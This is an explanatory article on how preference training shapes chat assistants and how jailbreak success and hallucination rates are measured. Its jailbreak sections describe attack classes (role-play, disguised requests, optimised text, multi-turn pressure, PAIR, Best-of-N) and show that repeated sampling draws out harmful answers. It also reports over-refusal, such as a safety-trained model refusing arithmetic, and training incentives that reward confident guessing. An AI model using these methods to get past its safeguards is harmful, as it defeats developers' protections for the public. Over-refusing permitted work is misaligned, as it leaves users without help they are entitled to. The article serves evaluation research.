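# How preference alignment affects jailbreaks and hallucination in chat and retrieval-augmented assistants

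## What are preference alignment, jailbreaks and hallucinations?

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model, a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. Developers train the model further to answer questions and follow instructions. Part of this further training is preference alignment, in which a person or another model marks the better of two answers to the same question, and training then makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. Developers use preference alignment to train assistants to help users, refuse harmful requests and tell the truth.

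Assistants can still fail in two ways after preference alignment. A jailbreak is a user input that gets the assistant to give help its developer trained it to refuse. A hallucination is a false statement that the assistant presents as fact. Both occur in assistants that answer from memory and in those that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetch documents and answer from them.

### From web text to a chat assistant

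A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. The pretrained model can continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably answer questions. It may follow a question with more questions, as on an exam paper. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. The paper describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, whose three-step training method became standard.

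The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers, then trained GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts to make similar answers more probable. SFT teaches the model to respond like an assistant, but not which of two plausible answers is better. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, notes that a model can still be unhelpful, dishonest or unsafe after SFT.

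Comparisons fill that gap, and people often find it easier to judge an answer than to write an expert one. For InstructGPT, contract labellers ranked between four and nine model answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. OpenAI used the pairs to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The training assumes the Bradley-Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a labeller prefers one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring answer has a 73% chance if the difference is 1, and 88% if it is 2.

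In the last step, the assistant answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the assistant to score higher. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers usually repeat it. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they keep revising the preference data, safety policies and reward models, so RLHF is closer to a continuing process than a single algorithm.

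People also use "RLHF" loosely for related methods. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats RLHF as one of several preference methods, including the direct methods described below. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a common further stage of training, is different because it uses a program to check answers, as in mathematics or code, rather than preferences.

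### The RLHF objective

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal of the reinforcement learning step as

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

In words: get the highest reward you can on average, minus a charge for drifting away from where you started. The symbols are these.

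- $x$ is a prompt, from the collection of prompts $\mathcal{D}$, and $y$ is an answer.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$; $\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights.
- $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the reward model's score, with $\phi$ for that model's own weights, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over prompts and over the answers the model gives.
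- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model as SFT left it.
- $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures the drift. It is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the model's own answers, and it is zero when the two models agree exactly.
- $\beta$ sets the price of drift. A large $\beta$ keeps the model close to the reference, while a small one lets it chase reward.

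The penalty is there because the reward model only estimates what people want, and its scores are unreliable for answers very different from those it was trained on. The penalty also stops the language model from collapsing into one high-scoring reply to every prompt. InstructGPT's version adds a third term, weighted by $\gamma$, that rewards the model for still predicting ordinary pretraining text well.

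The objective has an exact best solution, which helps to explain a good deal about both failures:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Here $Z(x)$ scales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward. In this ideal form, preference training therefore reweights answers that the model could already give. A low reward makes a harmful answer rare but not impossible, and the model may keep the knowledge behind it. Rafailov and colleagues treat this kind of selection as the purpose of preference training. In their example, a developer may want a model to know about a misconception that half the population holds, without asserting it in half of its replies.

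### DPO, with one pair worked through

PPO-based RLHF is heavy machinery. It keeps four models in memory at once: the assistant, the reference, the reward model and a "value" model that estimates future reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model and the reinforcement learning loop. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution above around, so that the reward becomes $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term containing $Z(x)$. Two answers to the same prompt share the same $Z(x)$, and Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between their rewards, so the awkward term cancels. What is left is a loss that a developer can compute straight from preference pairs:

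$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)\big)\big]$$

$$\Delta_w=\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x),\qquad \Delta_l=\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$$

The preferred answer is $y_w$ ("winner") and the rejected one is $y_l$ ("loser"). $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are their log-probabilities minus those under the reference model, and the average $\mathbb{E}$ is now over prompts and their answer pairs. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ has the same role as before. Training lowers the loss by raising the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, each measured against its probability under the reference model.

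For example, a prompt might ask when a town's library opened, with a preferred answer that gives the right year and a rejected answer that gives a wrong one. Long answers have tiny probabilities, so their natural logarithms are easier to work with. If the reference model assigns log probabilities of −12 to the preferred answer and −10 to the rejected one, the wrong answer is about seven times as likely as the right one. With $\beta=0.1$, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' paper, the loss is calculated as follows.

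| State of the model | Log-probability, preferred | Log-probability, rejected | Number inside $\sigma$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, same as reference | −12.0 | −10.0 | 0.1 × (0 − 0) = 0 | 0.693 |
| After a little training | −11.5 | −10.5 | 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.1 | 0.644 |
| After more training | −10.0 | −13.0 | 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5 | 0.474 |
| Another possible outcome | −13.0 | −16.0 | 0.1 × (−1 + 6) = 0.5 | 0.474 |

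In the second row, the loss has dropped but the wrong answer is still more likely than the right one, because the loss measures change relative to the reference model, not which answer is more likely. In the last row, both answers have become less likely than they were at the start, yet the loss is the same as in the row above. The lost probability has gone to other answers, about which this pair contains no information.

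The size of each update depends on how badly the model currently orders the pair. The weight is $\sigma$ of the negative of the number in the fourth column, so it starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.38 once that number reaches 0.5. Pairs that the model already orders correctly have less and less effect on the updates.

### Jailbreaks and refusals

Suppose a school runs an assistant trained not to write coursework for pupils to hand in as their own. If a pupil asks for a finished essay and the assistant declines because the request counts as harmful, that is a refusal. If the pupil reworks the request until the assistant writes the essay, the pupil has jailbroken it. If the assistant declines a harmless request, such as how to kill a frozen program, because "kill" sounds violent, that is over-refusal. Developers worry about jailbreaks that obtain far more dangerous help than an essay, and researchers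 usually report the share of jailbreak attempts that succeed as an attack success rate (ASR).

Most jailbreaks fall into a few broad classes. Disguised requests hide a harmful aim behind an innocent one, such as a claimed educational purpose. Role-play gives the assistant a character or fictional setting to which its usual rules supposedly don't apply. Machine-optimised text is produced by a program that repeatedly alters an input until the assistant stops refusing, and it can look like gibberish to people. Multi-turn pressure moves a conversation in small steps towards something the assistant would have refused if asked outright.

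Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, sort attacks by the gap in training that each one exploits. Attacks that exploit "competing objectives" create a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in which the model favors helpfulness. Disguised requests often work this way. "Mismatched generalization" arises because pretraining covers far more text than any preference dataset can, so the model knows about some subjects on which it was never trained to refuse. They take these two categories from earlier work and add a third, lack of robustness, where training examples are too sparse in parts of the harmful region and small changes to an input make the model comply. They also acknowledge that researchers do not yet understand well why safeguards fail against particular attacks.

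### Hallucinations and abstention

A factual hallucination is a confident statement that is false about the world. For example, an assistant might state that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1899, when it actually opened in 1889. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) stress that hallucinations are plausible, since current models rarely write nonsense. In one of their examples, a model was asked for Kalai's birthday, but only if it knew the date, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

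An answer is unfaithful if the supplied documents do not support it, whether or not it is true. For example, if a museum leaflet gives a closing time of five o'clock and an assistant working from it answers "six", that answer is unfaithful. But if the museum has changed its closing time to six since it printed the leaflet, "six" is true and the faithful answer, "five", is false.

Papers use different terms for types of hallucination. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) follows an earlier survey in separating factuality errors, which conflict with what is known about the world, from faithfulness errors, which involve the supplied context or the instructions. Kalai and colleagues use the older terms "intrinsic" for hallucinations that contradict the user's prompt and "extrinsic" for those that contradict the training data or external reality.

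If someone had asked about Sunday hours and the leaflet did not list any, the right reply would have been that the leaflet does not say. This is called abstention. Refusal also withholds an answer, but a model refuses because answering could cause harm, and abstains because it lacks the knowledge to answer. To abstain at the right moments, a model needs some calibration, which means that its confidence matches how often it is right.

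### What a preference label rewards

A preference label records which answer a labeller preferred, but not why or by how much. A labeller with a few minutes and no expertise in the subject can see at once that an answer is clear, complete and confidently worded, but needs longer to find out whether it is true.

Suppose a model faces obscure questions and can guess correctly 30% of the time. Labellers compare each guess with an honest "I don't know". They prefer every correct guess, as well as the 60% of wrong guesses they fail to catch, because those look like answers. Guessing then wins 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 72% of comparisons, even though most guesses are wrong. Labellers would have to catch more than 71% of the wrong guesses for abstaining to win most comparisons. A reward model that cannot tell correct guesses from wrong ones will score guessing above abstaining by ln(0.72/0.28), or about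 0.94. In the ideal RLHF solution with $\beta=0.1$, that gap multiplies the odds of guessing rather than abstaining by more than 12,000. Actual training may not go that far, but it pushes in the same direction.

So the problem is poorly checked labels rather than preference training itself. With careful labels, the same method would teach the model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues make a related argument about tests that give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing is always the better strategy. Their argument is about test scores rather than human preference labels, but the incentive is similar.

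Harm poses a different problem because the labels can contradict each other. Suppose a user asks which household cleaners must never be mixed. One labeller prefers the full answer because it prevents accidents, while another prefers a refusal because the full answer names a dangerous mixture. The reward model has to fit both preferences with a single score. Ouyang and colleagues faced this conflict and had their labellers put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. According to Peláez-González and colleagues, Anthropic collected data for the two kinds of query separately, with some workers choosing the most helpful answers and others looking for the most harmful ones. This gives cleaner labels, but the model must still learn where the boundary lies for requests that belong to both kinds.

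Noise in the preference data makes all this worse. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment that shares its title with Lambert's book, assumes that preferences contain errors and differ between people. Using a language model as the labeller is cheap, but the assistant may then inherit that model's biases. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, also point out that the popular open preference datasets are mostly crowd-sourced and general-purpose, with no explicit attention to qualities such as truthfulness.

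### The assistant as deployed

A chat assistant usually has other parts besides the model, and these vary by product. In a typical product, an input classifier, a smaller program that looks for harmful requests, screens the user's message first. A retriever may then fetch documents. The model receives the message, any documents and a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and is normally hidden from the user. The model then writes a reply, which an output classifier can block before the user sees it.

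Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, divide the retrieval side into steps. In indexing, which happens in advance, software cuts the documents into chunks and turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning near each other. In retrieval, it turns the user's question into a vector too and fetches the nearest chunks. In augmentation, it gives those chunks to the model, usually by inserting them into the prompt, and in generation the model writes the answer. An error at any step can lead to a false statement in the answer. For example, if the retriever fetches the wrong leaflet, a model that follows it faithfully will give the wrong closing time.

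Preference training changes only one part of this stack, the model's weights. The index, the retriever, the wording of the system prompt and the classifiers stay the same. The new weights change how the model responds to what these parts pass to it, including whether it follows the system prompt when a user argues against it, sticks to the retrieved text, and says so when that text has no answer.

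This affects what any test of an assistant can establish. Someone who runs an open-weight model, one whose weights are free to download, controls the system prompt and has no classifiers unless they add some. A harmful answer in that setup is a failure of the model's own training. Inside a product, the same model may write the same answer, but an output classifier may stop it.

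## How is resistance to jailbreaks measured?

A lower attack success rate (ASR) is meant to indicate a more resistant model. But the rate also depends on which requests the testers chose, how many attempts they allowed and how they judged the answers, so two teams can test the same model correctly and publish very different rates.

### The steps of a jailbreak test

Most tests follow the same sequence.

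1. The testers choose a set of harmful requests, often between 50 and a few hundred.
2. They run one or more attacks, each of which turns a request into new prompts, for instance by translating it or setting it inside a story. Careful testers also send the plain requests, as a baseline.
3. They send the prompts to the model and save its answers. Here they have to fix a length limit and a temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. At temperature zero it always picks the likeliest token, so it repeats itself.
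4. A judge labels each answer. The judge can be a person, a search for phrases such as "I'm sorry", a purpose-built classifier or a general language model with scoring instructions.
5. The testers turn the labels into a rate.

The last step is to choose how to turn the judge's verdicts into a rate. Suppose testers try 50 requests ten times each, and the judge flags 25 of the 500 answers as harmful, each for a different request. Then 5% of the answers are harmful, but 50% of the requests worked at least once. Researchers have called both figures the attack success rate (ASR), and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found that papers often leave the definition ambiguous.

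### HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT

Current practice goes back to three benchmarks from 2024. Until then, most teams built their own tests. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) counted at least nine different set-ups in earlier papers and proposed a common one, *HarmBench*. It contains 510 harmful behaviours in seven subject areas, such as cybercrime and misinformation. Of these, 200 are plain requests, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 come with a supporting document and 110 come with an image. Developers may tune their attacks and defences on 100 behaviours, and the other 410 are for testing.

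HarmBench also fixes the temperature at zero and limits answers to 512 tokens. With older phrase-matching judges, changing the length limit changed ASR by up to 30%. For most behaviours, the judge is a version of Llama 2 13B that Mazeika and colleagues trained on labelled answers. It counts an answer as a success if the model clearly tries to do the harmful task, even if, for example, the code it writes would not run.

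JailbreakBench pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on similar subjects, so it can also detect over-refusal. Its public collection of attack prompts lets other researchers repeat published results.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, started from a different complaint, that many celebrated jailbreaks produced nothing of use. One paper had claimed 43% success against GPT-4 by translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, the full answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their benchmark has 313 requests in six categories. Leading models refuse all of them when asked plainly, and each has a checkable answer that a person with internet access could write within an hour. The score for an answer is

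$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

A language model supplies all three inputs. "Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The other two, "specific" and "convincing", are ratings from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An answer that does not refuse and is rated 4 for specific and 2 for convincing scores (0.75 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.5. A refusal scores 0, and so does a reply that agrees to help but offers nothing specific or convincing.

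The two benchmarks can therefore score the same answer differently. HarmBench counts a detailed attempt with a fatal error as a successful attack, while StrongREJECT may give it a low score. StrongREJECT's score is closer to measuring what an attacker gains, but HarmBench's rule seems better suited to studying preference training, which mainly changes whether a model complies with a request.

Souly and colleagues compared StrongREJECT's language-model judge and HarmBench's classifier with five labellers' ratings of 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, both judges overestimated harm by only about 0.01 on average, while a search for refusal phrases overestimated it by 0.48.

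Researchers in 2026 still use these parts, often in new combinations. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 requests from AdvBench, a 2023 set, and a Qwen3 model given StrongREJECT's scoring instructions. *MultiBreak* (2026) extends testing to conversations of several turns and adds newer open judges such as Qwen3Guard. Much of this work omits commercial assistants. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) leaves them out because its test questions would violate the providers' terms of service. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) also covers only open-weight models, partly because harmful queries often led to account suspensions. For commercial products, the public relies largely on system cards, in which developers report their own tests.

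### The jailbreak tax

Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks make a model more willing to answer but less able to. To separate the two effects, they tested 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model trained to drop its safety behaviour. Dolphin answers forbidden requests even without a jailbreak, so any change in its score had to come from a change in its ability. The jailbreaks that most often stopped ordinary models from refusing tended to lower the quality of Dolphin's answers.

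They then gave GPT-4o 171 harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with the same jailbreaks applied. Again, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to reduce accuracy. Later researchers called this loss the "jailbreak tax". Because of it, counting non-refusals overstates how much usable help an attack obtains.

The tax is only a tendency, and some attacks largely avoid it. The most effective attacks in the study used a second language model to rewrite the request, and they obtained detailed answers. An attacker who picked the best of the 37 attacks for each request would have scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on all three ordinary models, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B.

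### Repeated attempts

If every attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

When $p$ is 1%, the chance of at least one success is 1% with one attempt, about 63% with 100 attempts, and about 98% with 392, even though the model is equally resistant in all three cases.

Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a paper that reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 89% for its new method and 31% for GCG, an established machine-optimised attack. The paper's researchers had sampled 392 answers to each request for the new method and kept the one with the highest score. They had taken only one answer per request for GCG, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about which method is better.

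Chouldechova and colleagues then tested repetition alone. They sent 160 plain requests from another study to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% succeeded at least once. The best of that study's 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% on this model, also with about 50 attempts. The judges were not identical, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but the elaborate attack may have added very little.

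Nguyen and colleagues found something similar at the default temperature of Ollama, a program for running open models. Their StrongREJECT-style judge counted no successes when they sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B once each, but when they sent each request 100 times, it counted at least one success for half of them. One researcher's informal reading put the share at 42%. Nguyen and colleagues hypothesize that alignment may make harmful answers improbable without ruling them out, which also follows from the ideal RLHF solution. The model is small and old, but the result still suggests that one refusal is weak evidence about what a user could get by repeating a request.

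The 63% figure is based on every request having the same 1% chance. In practice, the chance varies between requests, and the table shows three ways it could average 1%.

| Success on a single attempt | ASR, one attempt | ASR, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every request: 1% | 1% | 63% |
| One request in ten: 10%; the rest: never | 1% | 10% |
| One request in a hundred: always; the rest: never | 1% | 1% |

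A single-attempt ASR therefore cannot be converted into a many-attempt ASR without knowing how success varies between requests. If repeated attempts at a given request are independent, the formula gives the highest many-attempt ASR possible for a given average single-attempt ASR. Chouldechova and colleagues found that Llama 2's average single-attempt rate stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures. But the share of requests that worked at least once in 49 attempts rose with temperature, because requests that had almost never succeeded began to succeed occasionally.

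The attempts may also depend on each other. At temperature zero, sending the same prompt 100 times is no more likely to succeed than sending it once. When an attacker learns from each refusal, later attempts are more likely to succeed than the first.

Even the ranking of attacks can depend on the number of attempts. On Vicuna 7B, another small open model, Nguyen and colleagues first measured success rates of 64% for an attack that keeps rephrasing the request and 32% for one that uses a fixed fictional scenario. The rephrasing attack was allowed up to 25 answers per request, and the fixed-scenario attack only one. When both were allowed up to five, the rephrasing attack's rate fell to 16% and the fixed-scenario attack's rose to 66%. The rephrasing attack's starting points were also cut from five to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

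### Errors by the judge

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of judge errors when each request gets one attempt:

$$\text{expected ASR}=\text{TPR}\times\alpha+\text{FPR}\times(1-\alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the true rate of harmful answers. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of harmless answers that it flags. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1%, TPR is 95% and FPR is 2%. The measured rate is then 0.95 × 1% + 0.02 × 99%, or about 2.9%. About two thirds of the recorded successes are false alarms, because there are 99 harmless answers for every harmful one. If better training halved $\alpha$ to 0.5%, the measured rate would fall only to about 2.5%.

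Repeated attempts make this much worse. Suppose the same judge scores a model that never gives a harmful answer. If its false alarms are independent, 100 attempts per request produce at least one false alarm for 87% of requests, so the model's measured ASR is 87%.

A judge can also be equally accurate on two models and still distort the comparison between them. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both have a true rate of harmful answers of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers. It misses more harmful answers from one model, giving a measured rate of 46%, and raises more false alarms on the other, giving a measured rate of 60%.

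Real judges make large errors, and not always in the same direction. Searching for refusal phrases is the crudest method. When Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small models, translation into rarely used languages ranked first under phrase matching, where it scored 96.0%, but last under the StrongREJECT-style judge, where it scored 2.7%. A check of 50 of Vicuna's answers showed why, as 31 of them just translated the request back into English. *PandaGuard* (2025) also reports poor agreement between a phrase-matching judge and language-model judges, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.071 and 0.126 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

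Small language models used as judges can make the opposite error and miss harmful answers. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, had eight judges label the same 900 answers from a Qwen model as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. The share labelled compliant ranged from 1.0% to 24.8% across the judges. The three smallest conventional models, with 8 or 9 billion parameters, labelled most of the compliant answers as evasive. The labelling instructions listed fiction, role-play and disclaimers as signs of evasion, and several of the attacks present harmful content in those forms.

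On a second set of 900 answers, Llama 3.1 8B judged none compliant. It still agreed with the reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 78% of them, because most were plain refusals. A judge can therefore have a high agreement rate without ever detecting a successful jailbreak. Compliance rates were closer together when the three small judges were excluded, with the highest rate 2.0 times the lowest on the first set and 2.7 times on the second. In samples of about 90 to 100 answers, human annotators put compliance at 27% and 28%, compared with the reference judge's 17% and 15% for the same answers.

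*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judging errors inflated the number of successful attacks. The study ran five attacks on four open-weight models, using 100 HarmBench requests, and collected 6,642 human labels. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the accuracy of four established judges was often close to the 50% expected from guessing. HarmBench's own classifier was 45% accurate on plain requests to Llama 3.1 8B and 58% accurate on plain requests to a larger Gemma model. In one comparison, the attack with the highest ASR had the lowest once the researchers corrected for false alarms. That attack, Best-of-N, makes many slightly altered copies of a prompt and keeps the answer that a judge rates most harmful, so it can select harmless answers that the judge has misclassified.

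This result doesn't show that judges perform at chance in ordinary tests, because people labelled only answers that a StrongREJECT judge had already flagged. The sample therefore leaves out the easy refusals and contains many difficult cases. It also can't show how many harmful answers that first judge missed. The share of false alarms is uncertain because the paper reports 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless answers but gives the percentages as 78% and 22%, respectively. The result is still compatible with the good agreement that Souly and colleagues found, since a judge may do well on a normal mixture of answers and badly on answers that an attack selected for their high scores.

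In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that the share of harmful answers a judge missed could also rise by up to 0.24 when the style of the answers changed. In *MultiBreak*, Llama Guard flagged many harmless answers. A GPT judge flagged fewer of them but agreed less with people overall.

*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) used GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 to label about 3,150 answers in ten languages as "safe", "unsafe" or "invalid". The two models' totals for these labels differed by only 1.7% to 3.4%. Similar totals are weaker evidence of agreement than an answer-by-answer comparison, because the two models could still have labelled individual answers differently.

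Several judges can also vote on whether an answer is unsafe. Indira Saravanan and Fraser, who expected their judges to disagree, counted an answer as unsafe when at least two of three flagged it. Voting helps only with errors that the judges do not share, and in *A Coin Flip for Safety* the judges were nearly unanimous about some behaviours but disagreed with the human labels. Having people check a sample of answers for each model and attack, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend, seems more useful, as does publishing the number of answers under each label, as Bin Safi does.

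### Static and adaptive tests

A static test uses the same fixed prompts for every model. It takes few resources to run and is repeatable, so it is useful for comparing one version of a model with the next. However, developers can train against known prompts, which improves the score more than the model's general resistance. Souly and colleagues found that two versions of the GCG attack worked against GPT-3.5 Turbo but not against the newer GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, and they suspected that developers had trained the newer models on such attacks.

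In an adaptive test, the attacker, who can be a person or a program, changes approach after seeing the model's replies. One widely used method, PAIR, has a second language model read each reply and revise the prompt. Adaptive attackers have defeated many published defences that looked strong in static tests.

Mazeika and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to resist GCG, updating the attacks as the model changed. GCG then succeeded against it 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B, one of the most robust open models of the time. The training helped less against attacks that worked differently from GCG, including PAIR. In HarmBench's wider comparison of 18 attacks and 33 models, no attack worked on every model and no model resisted every attack.

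A low attack success rate (ASR) in an adaptive test shows only that a particular attacker rarely succeeded with particular tools and a given number of attempts. A useful report therefore describes the attacker, the tools and the number of attempts.

### The model alone or the whole product

An output classifier can hide a difference in resistance between two models. Suppose one model answers 20% of attacks harmfully, and the classifier in its product blocks 90% of those harmful answers. The product's ASR is 2%. A second product would have the same ASR if its model answered only 10% of attacks harmfully but its classifier blocked only 80% of the harmful answers.

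To measure the effect of preference training, testers need the figure for the model without the classifiers, ideally before and after training. To assess the risk a hosted assistant poses to the public, they need the figure for the product. Most of the academic results above come from open-weight models without production safeguards, and many of those models are small or several years old. The results are good evidence of how tests can mislead, but they are a poor guide to how often today's commercial assistants fail.

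### Over-refusal

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero but is useless, so testers also need to send harmless requests and report how many the model refuses. XSTest, from 2023, has 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words or themes, along with 200 unsafe ones for contrast. OR-Bench has about 80,000 harmless prompts that look harmful, including a hard subset of roughly 1,000.

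*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows what attack success rate can miss. They used supervised fine-tuning to teach a version of Llama 3 8B without safety training to refuse harmful requests. The measurement problem is the same with preference training. In one run they mixed in ordinary instructions with helpful answers, and in another they instead used harmless prompts that closely resembled the harmful ones.

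| Model | ASR on three harmful sets | Refusals, OR-Bench hard subset | Refusals, school maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 80% to 86% | 17% | 0% |
| After, with ordinary instructions | 0% to 1.4% | nearly 100% | 96% |
| After, with closely matched harmless prompts | 2% to 8% | 59% | 1% |

The second model has the best ASR of the three, but it also refuses to do arithmetic. Xue and colleagues detected refusals by searching for phrases, which is unreliable for harmful requests, as the translation attack showed. But a solution to a maths problem rarely contains an apology that could be mistaken for a refusal, so the 96% refusal rate is probably roughly accurate.

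The requests in a "harmful" set can cause the reverse problem. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of the 160 prompts behind the comparison of 17 jailbreaks were not harmful, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Answering the harmless prompts in such a set worsens a model's ASR, so models that over-refuse score better.

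## How is hallucination measured?

The same set of answers can give a hallucination rate of 15%, 21% or 33%, depending on what the testers divide the number of errors by. The rate also depends on whether they check answers against real-world facts or against a document, how they score "I don't know", and how often the judge or the answer key is wrong.

### Recall and faithfulness

Testers usually measure factual hallucinations and unfaithful answers separately. In a recall test, the model gets no documents and must answer a question from what it learned in training. Testers compare its response with an answer key. In a faithfulness test, also called a grounding test, testers give the model documents and tell it to use only those. They check its answer against the documents, even where the documents are wrong.

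A good score on one kind of test doesn't guarantee a good score on the other. In the earlier example of the outdated museum leaflet, the true answer, "six", would pass a recall test but fail a faithfulness test, and the leaflet's "five" would do the reverse.

### From an answer to a score

A judge can check a one-claim answer, such as the year the Eiffel Tower opened, directly against an answer key. A biography may contain dozens of claims, so testers usually have a language model split it into short statements that can each be true or false. The model also rewrites the statements so that each makes sense alone, for example by replacing "she" with "Marie Curie". For each statement, software looks for evidence in Wikipedia, search results or the supplied documents, and a judge decides whether the evidence supports it. FActScore, a method from 2023, does this for biographies and reports the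 share of statements that Wikipedia supports.

Suppose a model writes that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won two Nobel Prizes, both in physics. The answer makes four statements, about her birthplace, her birth year, the number of prizes and their subject. The last is false, because her second prize was in chemistry. A tester who measures the share of true statements would score the answer 75%, while one who counts any answer containing a falsehood as a hallucination would give it zero. Kalai and colleagues use the all-or-nothing definition in their theory, although they say it would be natural to count degrees of error in long answers.

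Scoring by the share of supported statements favours short answers. A model that wrote only that Curie was born in Warsaw would score 100%. Some tests therefore also give credit for the number of supported statements, up to a target.

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) avoids these difficulties by using only short questions with a single answer. It leaves open whether models that do well on such questions also write accurate long answers.

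### Accuracy and three hallucination rates

Suppose two models are given the same 100 questions. Model A gets 60 right and 35 wrong, and abstains on 5. Model B gets 55 right and 15 wrong, and abstains on 30.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (right answers over all questions) | 60/100 = 60% | 55/100 = 55% | A |
| Errors over all questions | 35/100 = 35% | 15/100 = 15% | B |
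| Errors over attempts | 35/95 = 37% | 15/70 = 21% | B |
| Errors over questions not answered correctly | 35/40 = 88% | 15/45 = 33% | B |

Dividing errors by the total number of questions gives the chance that a user's question gets a false answer. Dividing errors by the number of questions the model attempts gives the chance that an attempted answer is false. Dividing errors by the number of questions not answered correctly gives the chance that a model without the right answer will state a wrong one.

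The last measure doesn't count correct answers. A model C that got 90 questions right and 10 wrong and never abstained would make fewer errors than A or B, but its rate would be 100%, the worst of the three. A model that abstained on every question would have a rate of zero.

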